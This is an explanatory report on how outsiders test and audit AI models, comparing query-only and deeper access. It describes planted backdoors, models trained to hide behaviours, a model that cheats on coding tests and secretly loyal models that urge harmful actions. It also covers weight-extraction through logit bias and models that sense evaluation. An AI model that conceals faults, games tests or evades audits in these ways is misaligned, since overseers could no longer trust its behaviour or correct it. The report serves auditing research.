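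Anthropic's fallback system is a more open form of substitution. Customers can choose in advance to have an older model, Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5, answer if a classifier declines a request to Fable 5.2. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article on independent tests of an earlier model, describes how such switches can still complicate a test. In one set of tests, Claude Fable 5 had an overall pass rate of 22.0%, but only 17.6% on tasks where its safeguards diverted answers to Opus 4.8. The article argues that a score with the classifiers off would describe a system the public can't use, while a score with them on may soon be out of date because Anthropic can retune them at any time. Anthropic records one such revision, to its safeguards on requests about developing advanced language models, in a change log to its report on Fable 5.

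### What stays inside the company

Public APIs don't reveal what a model was trained on. If a model correctly answers an obscure question about a pathogen, a tester can't tell whether it repeated a passage from its training data or worked out the answer. The difference matters because a model that can work out one answer may be able to work out others that nobody has published.

Even invited evaluators rarely, if ever, receive training data, model internals or basic documentation of how a developer trained and deployed a model, according to Brundage and colleagues. Developers acknowledge that they need such information to be confident in their own safeguards. In the arrangements with the most access that the paper describes, government institutes and the non-profit evaluators METR and Apollo Research still worked through an API. Across these arrangements, the only additions were helpful-only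 models, some reasoning text, limited documents, private assurances from the company and one staff interview.

Monitoring records also stay with the developer. Anthropic requires 30-day data retention on Fable 5.2. A tester's questions may end up in training data, since companies often won't promise evaluators not to train on test material. A later model might then refuse the tester's exact questions but answer similar ones.

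Ordinary customers also can't test models that a developer hasn't released or uses only internally. They can't test some models on sale either. Claude Mythos 5.2 has the same capabilities as Fable 5.2, but Anthropic offers it only to organisations that pass one of its verification programmes. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should also look at internal models, because a model can do harm even if the company never releases it. For example, an agent that works on a company's own code could damage that code, and a bounty on public products would not catch the fault in advance.

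### Why developers hold back

One concern is that outputs can reveal how a model is built. Carlini and colleagues demonstrated this in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). In its last step, a language model turns an internal list of h numbers into a score for each of the V words in its vocabulary, by multiplying the list by a table W with V rows and h columns:

scores = W × internal list

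Each list of scores has V entries, but the lists can vary in only h independent directions, and h is much smaller than V. Anyone who collects enough complete lists can count those directions to learn h, then recover W up to a change of coordinates. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only the few most likely words, but its logit bias setting let customers raise or lower the score of any word. The researchers used it to push one word after another into the top few until they had read the whole list. They recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20. The values of h were 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage.

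OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder. One remedy the researchers had suggested was to forbid logit bias and log-probabilities in the same request. Such a ban would also hinder honest testers, who can use the two features together to look up the probability of any opening word, including an unlikely one that would begin a harmful answer. With log-probabilities alone, they see only the few most likely words, so they can't detect a harmful answer this way until it is already fairly likely.

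Competitors can also copy a model by training a smaller one on its outputs, a technique called distillation. Access to the model's full reasoning would help them, because it contains the intermediate steps as well as the answer. Anthropic says its summaries help to prevent misuse but doesn't specify what kind.

Privacy is another reason to withhold training data and user records, since either may contain personal information. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that even authorities in the European Union must follow strict principles of necessity and proportionality when they handle such data.

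Deeper access can also be misused. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Someone who can fine-tune a model and study its classifiers may learn how to bypass them, and that knowledge could leak. Companies may also worry about embarrassing findings, evaluators who take know-how to competitors, and the staff time that supervision takes.

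These are strong reasons not to give anonymous customers everything, but they are weaker for testers the developer has already vetted. Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that expire automatically, records of everything an evaluator does, and tools that show part of the model's internals without handing over the weights. Anthropic and OpenAI already select the participants in their biology bounties and bind them to secrecy, so they could show them classifier scores with less risk than if they showed the public. Supervision would still take staff time, and a leaked score might help an attacker as much as it helped the tester.

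### What ordinary access makes possible

Anthropic requires no special approval for Fable 5.2 on its API, so a customer can start testing at once, and thousands of people can test the model at the same time. They test the service that businesses use in their products.

Individuals can afford to test a model through an API. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (a token is a piece of text, often shorter than a word). At 2,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens per attempt, a thousand attempts would cost $16 for input and $40 for output, or $56 in all. The output count includes the hidden reasoning, which Anthropic also charges for. Long conversations and agents would cost much more, but still far less than the hardware to run a large open model.

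Cen and Alur make a broader case for testing through queries. Auditors can definitively attribute a harmful output to the system that produced it, whereas other forms of access give less conclusive evidence. For example, a suspicious document in the training data may have had no effect on the model's behaviour. Because the test doesn't depend on how the model works inside, auditors can also use it on different developers' systems and repeat it after a model changes. They can also test situations that haven't yet arisen in real use. But queries can't establish what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice, so Cen and Alur treat black-box access as the minimum for a meaningful audit and say some audits need more.

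## What can be inferred from queries alone

A tester who sends a model a thousand requests and gets only harmless replies has some evidence that the model is safe, but less than it may seem. The strength of that evidence depends mostly on how rare failures are and how closely her requests resemble the ones that would cause them.

### The chance of seeing a rare failure

Suppose, for illustration, that a model gives a dangerous answer to one in 10,000 requests of a certain kind. If p is the failure rate and a tester sends n independent requests, the chance that every reply is harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that she sees at least one failure is therefore:

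1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 1,000 requests, she has about a 10% chance of seeing the failure. She needs about 30,000 for a 95% chance.

| Failure rate | 100 requests | 1,000 requests | 30,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 3% |

Sending 30,000 short requests to Claude Fable 5.2 would cost $1,680, at $56 per thousand. A determined freelancer could afford that once, but could not repeat it for every subject the model can discuss.

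A failure that most testers miss can still happen often in use. If a model answers one in 10,000 requests of a certain kind dangerously, a million such requests will produce about 100 dangerous answers. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that developers usually test models on hundreds or thousands of queries, while released models process billions a day.

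### What a clean record shows

A tester who has seen no failures can still put an upper limit on the failure rate. She solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p, the failure rate at which n harmless replies in a row would have only a 5% chance of happening. When p is small, the answer is close to 3/n. After 1,000 harmless replies, she can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3 in 1,000, and after 30,000 that it is below 1 in 10,000. Sending more requests lowers the limit but never brings it to zero.

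Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that don't appear in a drug trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who combine such trials, warns against concluding from zero events that a drug is safe, and advises them to ask how thoroughly the trial looked for side effects. The same question applies to AI testing. If a tester recognises only half of the dangerous answers she receives, her upper limit doubles to 6/n. This could easily happen in biology, where a layperson may not know whether a set of instructions would work.

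The limit covers only the kind of request she sampled. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, notes that the rule also works for subgroups of patients, such as an age group. In that case, n is the size of the subgroup. If only 300 of 30,000 harmless replies were to questions in Welsh, the limit would be 1 in 10,000 for the whole mixture but 1 in 100 for Welsh.

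The same review describes regulatory guidance that companies should not estimate how common a side effect is from voluntary reports. Bounty reports have the same weakness, since six reports could come from 600 attempts or six million. A developer could count the attempts in its logs, but bounty hunters are trying to cause failures, so their success rate is a poor guide to how often ordinary customers run into them.

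### Repeating a request and varying it

Two models might both have a failure rate of one in 10,000. The first might have a one in 10,000 chance of giving a dangerous answer to any request, while the second always gives a dangerous answer to one request in 10,000 and never to the others. A tester who sends 30,000 different requests has a 95% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer from either model. If she sends the same request 30,000 times, her chance is still 95% with the first model but only one in 10,000 with the second, because the request she picked either always fails or never does.

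Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, estimated the probability that each of many requests would produce a harmful output. Many requests that models nearly always refused still had a small chance of succeeding. The researchers then used the highest probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set of requests.

The method relies on the logarithm of the highest success probability shrinking in magnitude by about the same factor with each tenfold increase in the number of requests. Suppose the worst of 100 requests succeeds one time in a million and the worst of 1,000 succeeds one time in 10,000. The logarithm has shrunk by a factor of 1.5. If the pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 requests will succeed about one time in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about one time in 60. A tester could therefore predict dangerous behavior before finding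 any single request that reliably produces it.

When the researchers used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. But most of their experiments used log-probabilities, which Anthropic's API doesn't return. They also tried estimating the probabilities by sampling at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 requests. At $56 per thousand replies, this would cost an outsider at least $56,000. The forecasts also depend on later requests resembling the tested ones, and an attacker who learns from each refusal will soon send different ones.

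### Triggers that volume misses

Some failures happen only when a request contains a particular feature. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose developer tested it on very little snow. A driver in a snowy region meets the untested condition on almost every trip. Let ε be the share of test inputs that contain the trigger, δ the share in real use, and m the number of tests. L is the difference in average harm between inputs with and without the trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the system otherwise behaves exactly like a safe one, the best possible estimate of average harm in use will, for at least one of the two systems, have an expected error of at least:

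(δL / 4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

Suppose the trigger appears in one in 10,000 test inputs but half of real inputs, and always causes the worst harm. After 1,000 tests, the expected error is still at least 11 percentage points.

This result applies to a tester who draws inputs at random from a fixed test set. A tester who thinks of snow can test the car in snow. Srivastava also considers testers who choose each query after seeing the earlier replies, and shows that even they can do no better than chance if the triggers are scattered at random among all possible inputs. But in that case real users would, on average, hit the triggers as rarely as testers do. The proof that a trigger can be common in use and practically impossible for any tester to find relies on a secret that only the people deploying the system know.

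A password is a simple version of such a secret. If a model misbehaves only when a request contains a certain string of 12 random letters, a billion random guesses have about one chance in 95 million of finding it. Adding testers would not improve those odds enough to matter. Someone would probably have to plant a trigger like this deliberately, so the result is a better reason to inspect how a developer trained its model than to expect such triggers in every product.

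Crowds are more useful for finding triggers that occur in ordinary life. Suppose a model gives dangerous medical advice in reply to one in 200 questions in Welsh, but never in English. A thousand testers who each send 100 questions in English will never see the fault. If ten of them write in Welsh instead, their 1,000 questions have a 99% chance of revealing it.

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) makes a similar point about jobs and settings, noting that outside researchers and users often see behaviour that may not appear in controlled tests. A crowd loses some of this advantage if its members all copy the same published attack. A bounty with a fixed set of questions also narrows the search, because testers can vary their methods but not the subject.

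### Different faults behind the same replies

Even a tester who measures a failure rate accurately may not know what she has measured. Suppose one model complies with 20% of harmful requests, and a filter stops 95% of its harmful replies. Users then receive harmful replies to 1% of such requests:

0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01

Suppose one model complies with 20% of harmful requests, but a filter blocks 95% of its harmful replies. Another model has no filter and complies with 1%. In a million harmful requests, each system gives about 10,000 harmful replies, so a tester can't distinguish them by their failure rates if the filter's message looks like an ordinary refusal. But if the filter breaks, or someone steals the first model and runs it without one, that model gives about 200,000 harmful replies.

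An API that labels blocked requests, as Anthropic's does for Fable 5.2, removes part of this uncertainty. A tester would see labels on 19% of her requests to the first system and none of those to the second. But if a classifier blocks a request before the model answers, the label doesn't show whether the model would have complied. The tester could ask the model why it refused, but Casper and colleagues note that language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match their actual reasoning.

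Accident investigators have the same difficulty as outside testers. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), an outside regulator or response team typically sees only inputs, outputs and visible behaviour, and needs help from the company that holds the model to learn more. A business that builds a product on another company's model can learn more on its own, because it has its logs, its system prompt and records of what its agents did.

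### Failures that seldom repeat

OpenAI's requirement that a prompt injection work at least half the time excludes less reliable attacks, but the same calculations show that it makes reports quicker to check. If an attack works half the time, an engineer who tries it five times has a 97% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. If it works 1% of the time, she needs about 300 tries for a 95% chance, and each try may involve an agent browsing websites for several minutes.

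The harm an attack does depends on how many agents encounter it, as well as how often it succeeds. If an attacker plants an instruction on a page that agents read a million times and it works 1% of the time, it hijacks 10,000 runs but falls below the announced threshold. An attack that works 60% of the time on a page that agents read 1,000 times hijacks only 600 runs but qualifies. OpenAI's more detailed rules allow some exceptions.

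The threshold measures how reliably an attack repeats, not how many situations it works in, so an attack that works every time in a single scenario would pass.

### Whether queries are enough for an audit

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. Auditors can test only a small fraction of the possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones matter, and their guesses can bias the results. A developer who knows the tests can change the model's replies to them without fixing the underlying fault. Auditors who find a fault can offer the developer little more than examples of it, and training the model on those examples may not remove the cause.

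Sycophancy is one example of what access to a model's internals could add. An auditor might worry that a model panders to its users' politics. With queries alone, she can pose as a conservative and then as a liberal and compare the answers, but a question she hasn't tried might still produce a difference. With access to the model's activations, she can train a small classifier to predict the user's politics from those activations. If the classifier can't do this, she has stronger evidence that the model doesn't pander in this way.

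The example is persuasive, but the test has limits. The classifier may fail because it is a poor one. If the classifier succeeds, that shows only that the model encodes the user's politics, not that it panders to the user.

Casper and colleagues also argue that white-box access makes attacks easier to find, because gradients show which changes to an input are likely to work. They note that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using open models. This supports their case, but it also means bounty hunters can get some of the benefit of white-box access by practising on an open model.

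Cen and Alur argue that black-box access is the minimum an auditor needs. The same training data or design can produce many different models, so an auditor who studies only the data or design can't tell how the released model behaves. They compare black-box testing to crash-testing a car, which shows what happens to the whole car. Having the model's weights is like being able to inspect every part of the car as well.

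Cen and Alur go too far in claiming that the results of a black-box audit are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system behaves in practice. Anyone can query an AI system repeatedly, whereas human recruiters could hide their prejudices from an auditor. But developers sometimes change a model during a test without telling the testers, and Srivastava cites research suggesting that models can detect when someone is evaluating them. Cen and Alur themselves say that ensuring audit evidence reflects the deployed system is an open problem.

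Cen and Alur accept that some audits need more than queries, so the two papers differ mainly on how often deep access is worth its drawbacks. Cen and Alur think auditors often don't need access to the entire training process, because they can't design a new audit around the details of every system. Casper and colleagues want auditors' access to increase with the level of scrutiny.

Queries are enough to answer some questions. New York City requires audits of automated hiring tools to compare how often the tools select people from different groups. An auditor can estimate those rates from a tool's outputs if she knows what real applicants look like. A rule that a model must never help anyone make a biological weapon is much harder to check, because a single harmful reply to any possible request would break it.

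Knowing what real users send may matter as much as seeing inside the model. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) argues that the debate over access has neglected how much data and computing power auditors need. One of Srivastava's results helps illustrate the need for data. Suppose an auditor can look inside a model with a detector that correctly identifies 90% of triggered requests and 90% of the rest. By Srivastava's formula, about 62,000 real requests and the same number of test requests are enough to estimate average harm to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence.

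But an auditor with a random sample of real requests could also send them through the API and grade the replies. By Hoeffding's inequality, which Srivastava also uses, about 740 requests would be enough for the same precision. The figure of 62,000 is sufficient but not the minimum, so the comparison exaggerates the gap. Still, a bounty hunter trying to estimate average harm might learn more from a representative sample of customers' requests than from the model's weights.

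### Proving a fault and ruling one out

One harmful reply can prove that a fault exists. If a developer claims that its model never gives instructions for a certain weapon, a tester can refute the claim with one transcript containing working instructions, without knowing how often the model gives them or why. API access is best suited to finding this kind of evidence, which is also what a bounty pays for.

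Ruling out a fault is much harder than finding one. Casper and colleagues point out that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. The 3/n limit, for example, assumes that future requests will resemble the tested ones. Charnock and colleagues add that results depend on the evaluator's techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, so if unskilled testers find no faults, that is weak evidence that none exist, even after many queries.

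Cen and Alur explain the difference with the logic of hypothesis testing. An auditor starts with a presumption and rejects it only if the evidence against it is strong enough. If she presumes that the system is safe and finds too little evidence to reject that, she hasn't confirmed that it is safe. New York's rules for hiring tools require "statistically significant" audits without saying what the auditor should presume. An auditor who presumes that a tool is fair can't get a statistically significant result confirming that it is.

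If auditors must prove that a model is unsafe, the developer has little reason to give them data or deeper access. Bounties also put the burden of proof on testers, who must prove each fault and usually receive nothing for evidence that a safeguard held. Regulators could instead presume that a model fails at least once in 10,000 requests until the developer shows otherwise. The developer would then have to produce about 30,000 harmless replies to a sample of requests that both sides accept as representative.

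Large crowds of testers also produce false alarms. Suppose a thousand testers each check whether a model treats two groups of users differently, and each accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. Even if the model treats the groups identically, about 50 testers will report a difference. Cen and Alur warn about this for repeated audits in general. A developer can deal with it by rerunning the most striking results on fresh inputs, but an outsider who sees only the published reports can't tell how many other people looked and found nothing. The problem doesn't arise with a transcript of working weapon instructions, because the transcript is dangerous however many other testers failed to get one.

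For high-stakes questions, Brundage and colleagues say that auditors who want reasonable or high assurance may need access to a model's internals or to the developer's records. Such access would let them check a filter separately or look for a suspicious trigger in the training data. But Casper and colleagues say that thoroughly analysing how a large model works is still an open challenge, so even an auditor with all the weights can't yet prove that a model has no dangerous behaviour.

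## Controlled experiments that vary what an auditor can see

Nobody has a full list of the faults in a commercial model, so nobody can say what share of them outside testers find. Researchers can get around this by planting a fault in a model themselves, giving auditors different tools or information, and counting how often they find the fault with each. The auditors in the experiments so far have been AI models, small trained programs or fixed lists of prompts, not people.

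### A planted fault and an automated investigator

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation. Others appear only in particular settings. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. Another is sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turns to specific legislation.

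The researchers planted each behaviour by training half of the models on conversations in which an assistant showed it, and the other half on 40,000 invented documents that described it, for instance as the finding of a fictional evaluation. Many of the models then disclosed the behaviour when asked. A deceptive model might not, so the researchers trained them to conceal it. Half of the models learned only from examples of evasive answers. The other half also learned from examples of revealing answers to avoid, which made them less likely to disclose the behaviour.

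The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could write a system prompt, send messages and continue a conversation, much as a customer can through a public API. In most runs it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to list ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and the run succeeded if another AI model judged any of them correct. The agent ran 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools, so each set's success rate comes from 896 runs.

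### Varied inputs did more than a view of the inside

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. Most of these successes involved behaviours the models showed openly, such as flattery and self-promotion.

Three of the extra tools get text out of a model in unusual ways without looking inside it: prefilling, raw text completion, and having the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to conceal information when writing as an assistant may reveal it when writing as someone else.

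These controls made almost no difference when the agent had to write the inputs itself. Its success rate rose only when it could give a hint to a second AI model, which then wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs, ran them all and returned the results.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, text completion or user messages, with the agent writing the inputs | 34.5% to 35.0% |
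| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| User messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Summaries of earlier automated conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

All five white-box tools did worse than the three tools with a helper. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations into features and gives each a short description. An activation oracle is a model trained to describe activations in words. The logit lens shows the likely next words partway through a model's computation. Two steering tools changed the activations, one to push the model towards more honest answers and the other towards more revealing ones. The oracle and steering towards revealing answers were the best of the five, and each beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. Steering towards honesty did harm because it often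 produced confessions to faults the models didn't have, and the agent followed those false leads.

This experiment compares particular tools, and only partly compares levels of access. The autoencoder, the oracle and the logit lens returned results from 50 prompts that the researchers had chosen in advance, so the agent couldn't use them on its own questions. The helper tools could return 100 new replies based on the agent's latest hypothesis. A white-box tool might have done better if the agent could have chosen the prompts.

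The study also can't show how much of the helpers' success came from the special controls and how much from the number and variety of inputs, because none of the 13 sets included a helper that wrote batches of ordinary chat messages. This matters for bounty hunters because anyone with API access can write a script in which one model questions another.

In the closest test, the agent could read summaries of chats that Petri, an automated auditing program, had already held with each model. Petri held long chats based on 106 fixed scenarios, and the agent saw summaries of the 50 most worrying. The summaries raised the number of runs in which it spotted models that agree with users who are wrong from 17 of 64 to 41 of 64. But overall it did slightly worse than without any extra tool. Most of the scenarios were about high-stakes sabotage, so they covered few of the planted behaviours.

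An earlier experiment gives a partial check on the ranking. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to keep three kinds of secret: a word, the user's gender, and an encoded instruction that the model follows but won't explain. A smaller AI model guessed the secret from a single exchange and whatever a tool had extracted. When the exchange began with a direct question about the secret, prefilled replies and prefilled user messages led to the right answer more than 90% of the time for gender and the encoded instruction. A random guess at the gender would be right half the time. Almost every method did poorly on the secret word. White-box tools helped with the gender and the instruction, but less than prefilling did.

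The researchers explain the weaker white-box results by noting that a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so its activations may contain no trace of it. The same tools helped in most settings when the model was answering ordinary questions that depended on the secret. An auditor with access to activations therefore still needs to ask questions that make the model use the secret.

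Black-box methods did better in both studies, but prefilling by itself worked very well in Cywiński and colleagues' study and not at all in AuditBench. Cywiński and colleagues chose the opening words themselves and tuned them on separate test questions, while the agent in AuditBench had to write its own. The AuditBench models had also been trained to resist prefilled openings.

### Evidence that the agent failed to use

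Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without making the agent more successful. They call this the tool-to-agent gap. For example, one of their models cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that works only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder returned a feature about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a strong clue. The agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and didn't find the cheating.

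Someone who already knows the answer can easily see that such a clue supports it, but the agent had to pick the right explanation from a huge number of possible ones. It had the same trouble with black-box evidence. Petri's summaries of another model described it becoming increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. This was the planted behaviour, but the agent interpreted it as sycophancy.

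The agent also made poor use of helpful tools. It never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. When it had prefilling, it often supplied an opening that the model would probably have written anyway, so it learned nothing new. The helper models did well partly because they did this work for the agent.

A tool can also divert the agent's effort from better uses. When the agent read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model only about a third as often, and in half of those runs it used the questions to test ideas from the summaries. It identified a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs with ordinary chat, but in only 37 with the summaries.

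When a clue did point the agent to the right subject, its success rate could rise sharply. In one version of the model that is sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, 8 with the sparse autoencoder, 14 with the activation oracle, and 15 with either prefilling or text completion and a helper. For the model that favours Anthropic researchers, none of the white-box tools helped. But when a helper got the model to write user messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then tested how the model treated people from different companies, and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

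These results suggest that a developer who gives testers activations or classifier scores should also give them time and software to interpret them. But the size of the gap may be specific to this agent, because Haiku 4.5 is a small model and the researchers expect more capable agents to need less help.

### Harder models and artificial faults

Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained each model. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and given the weaker secrecy training, but in 22.2% of runs on models trained on conversations and given the stronger secrecy training. In that hardest group, 9 of the 12 extra tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

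The overall success rate of text completion with a helper, 58.0%, is misleading because the rate varied widely with how the models had learned their behaviour. It was 86.6% and 82.6% on the two groups of models that had learned from documents. Since all four groups are the same size, the overall rate implies only about 31% on the models that had learned from conversations. Text completion suits a model that learned its behaviour from documents, but an outside tester seldom knows how a commercial model acquired a fault, so she can't choose her tool on that basis.

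The effect of white-box tools also varied with how the models were trained. The tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models with document training and weaker secrecy training, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with stronger secrecy training. The researchers had developed all the tools on 12 models with the weaker secrecy training, so the tools may have been partly fitted to those models.

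Cywiński and colleagues found by accident that the way a secret word is planted in a model can greatly affect how easily white-box tools find it. In an early draft of their paper, these tools were unrealistically good at finding the word, because the training data contained little else and had biased the model's activations towards it. When the researchers added ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data, the tools' advantage disappeared.

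A fault that arises during ordinary training may be spread more widely through a model than one that researchers add in a short extra round of training, which would make it harder to see in the model's activations. But it might be easier to find by chatting with the model, because nobody has trained the model to conceal it. A commercial model that flatters its users, for example, will usually do so openly. The success rates in these experiments are therefore more useful for comparing tools than for estimating what share of real faults a tester would find.

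### When the auditor doesn't know whom to suspect

Auditors can also differ in what they know before they begin. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) studied models with a secret loyalty, which covertly advance the interests of a particular person or group. Their models encourage users to take extreme and harmful actions, but only when the user already holds extreme views and the actions would benefit one politician. The three main models misbehaved about 70% of the time in test conversations that met these conditions, and almost always acted like ordinary assistants in other conversations.

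The researchers audited the models at five levels of knowledge. At the first level, the auditor knows only that models can have hidden objectives. At the second, she also knows that they can be secretly loyal to someone. At the third, she also knows the conditions that set off the behaviour. At the fourth, she knows the politician's name instead of those conditions, and at the fifth, she knows both.

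At each level, the researchers used five fixed methods, including direct questions, prefilled replies and raw text completion. Each method had ten prompts, each run three times, for 150 replies per model. The researchers tested seven trained models, some of which had learned from data in which the harmful examples were diluted.

| Auditor's knowledge | Detection in the three main models | Detection in the three models with diluted data |
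|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 to 3: no name | 0% | 0% |
| Level 4: the politician's name | 3.3% to 6.0% | 0% to 0.7% |
| Level 5: the name and the conditions | 4.7% to 16.7% | 0.7% to 4.0% |

The seventh model, which had seen no examples of when to refuse, gave similar results to the main three. Across all seven models, the auditors got 3,150 replies without the name and detected nothing. By the 3/n rule, each set of 150 replies puts an upper limit of about 2% on the detection rate. But each set contains only 50 different prompts, so the results are weak evidence of what a more inventive questioner would find.

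An admission counted only if the model named the right politician, conditions and behaviour. A tester who got a vague hint of political bias would have scored zero, although she might have gone on to find the rest.

Petri could hold whole conversations and follow up on replies, but it didn't trigger the behaviour at the first three levels either. At the fifth level, human reviewers saw the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the main models, but they also saw similar behaviour in 70% of conversations with the smallest model before any loyalty training. That model will apparently go along with extreme requests on behalf of many people, so a harmful reply doesn't by itself prove loyalty to one of them.

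Comparing results for different names can separate the two explanations. When the researchers repeated the fixed methods on the middle-sized model with other politicians' names, the detection rate was 18% for the right politician and 4% to 8% for four others. A tester can make this comparison through an ordinary API by changing the name in her messages, provided she suspects the right person. Testing 100 possible beneficiaries under 10 possible sets of conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 20,000 conversations.

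Inspecting the training data worked better. The researchers drew 100 random conversations from each of the three diluted datasets and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate how concerning each one was, without telling it what to look for. In the first dataset, where 12.5% of the examples were harmful, 5 of the 7 conversations with the highest rating were harmful. The figure was 3 of 5 at 6.25% and 1 of 3 at 3.125%. The first sample probably contained about 12 harmful conversations, so Haiku gave more than half of them a lower rating, but an investigator needs only one clear example to start asking questions.

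The numbers are too small to measure accuracy well, and the method depends on how much of the data is harmful. If 3.125% of the conversations are harmful, a random sample of 100 has about a 96% chance of including at least one, but the chance falls to about 1% if only one in 10,000 is harmful. Lamerton and Roger also warn that an attacker could write training data that looks innocent. Outsiders rarely see training data, so this check is mainly useful to developers.

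The researchers didn't try any white-box tools, so the study shows that these black-box audits failed but not whether an auditor with the weights would have succeeded. The researchers encourage others to test that on their models.

### Trading access for data

If a developer refuses access to a model's internals, an auditor might ask for more queries or computing power instead. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho measured how far these can make up for the missing access. They used a probe as the auditor, which is a small neural network that receives whatever the auditor can see and learns from labelled examples to give the right answer.

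The researchers increased access in steps. The probe first received only the model's output, then also the scores or probabilities behind it, and then the model's hidden layers (the activations at successive stages of the computation), starting near the output and working back. They increased data by allowing more queries or transcripts, and computing power by making the probe larger. They trained probes for every combination of access, data and computing power.

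The results were plotted as level curves, each joining the combinations that give the same quality of audit. Suppose the axes are access and data. If a curve slopes down from high access and little data to low access and plenty of data, an auditor can make up for missing access with more data. If it runs parallel to the data axis, more data doesn't improve the audit.

For two of the three tasks, they measured quality by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If a probe scores each reply for how likely it is to be a lie, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest reply. A probe that guesses gets 0.5, a perfect one gets 1, and one that gets 0.90 puts one pair in ten in the wrong order.

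#### Detecting lies

The lie detection task used four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A user asked whether a simple statement was true, and a system prompt told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probe had access to the question and the reply but not the system prompt. Its scores below are averaged over the four models.

| | No hidden layers | One hidden layer |
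|---|---|---|
| 100 transcripts | about 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts | 0.90 | 0.98 |

(The 0.73 is 0.90 minus the reported gain of about 0.17.) An auditor with one hidden layer and 100 transcripts did slightly better than one with no hidden layers and 30 times as many transcripts. More transcripts therefore made up for most of the missing access, but no auditor in the experiment reached 0.98 without a hidden layer. Nearly all the benefit came from the layer closest to the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts, using a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

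The averages combine models with different results, so this pattern may not hold in general. If it did, a developer could give auditors most of the benefit of white-box access by sharing the activations of one layer. Using only the reply's text, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral. Full access added 0.08 on Gemma and 0.21 on Mistral. On Mistral, deeper layers kept helping, and more data could replace the missing layers. An access rule based on one model could therefore be wrong for another.

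A bigger problem is that the probes had learned to recognise one kind of lie. When the researchers tested them on other kinds, such as a model denying knowledge to a user who has said he means harm, the average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For lies in which a model under similar pressure picks an answer it wouldn't otherwise give, the probes did no better than guessing on Llama and Mistral. More training data made the scores on new kinds of lies slightly worse at every hidden layer. The researchers suggest that the probes may have partly learned to detect the instruction to deceive, which ordinary lies don't involve.

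#### Measuring fairness and catching substituted answers

For the fairness task, the researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers, simple programs that sort people into two classes. The probe had to estimate the gap, on a scale from 0 to 1, between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. More data and a larger probe mattered most. For probes of moderate size or larger, going from 4 to 100 queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to hidden layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

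This makes sense because the gap is defined by the classifier's outputs, which an auditor with black-box access already has. The benefit of a larger probe is harder to interpret because some of the smallest probes had only one or two neurons per layer to process 100 queries. Part of the improvement may come from replacing a probe that was too small for its input.

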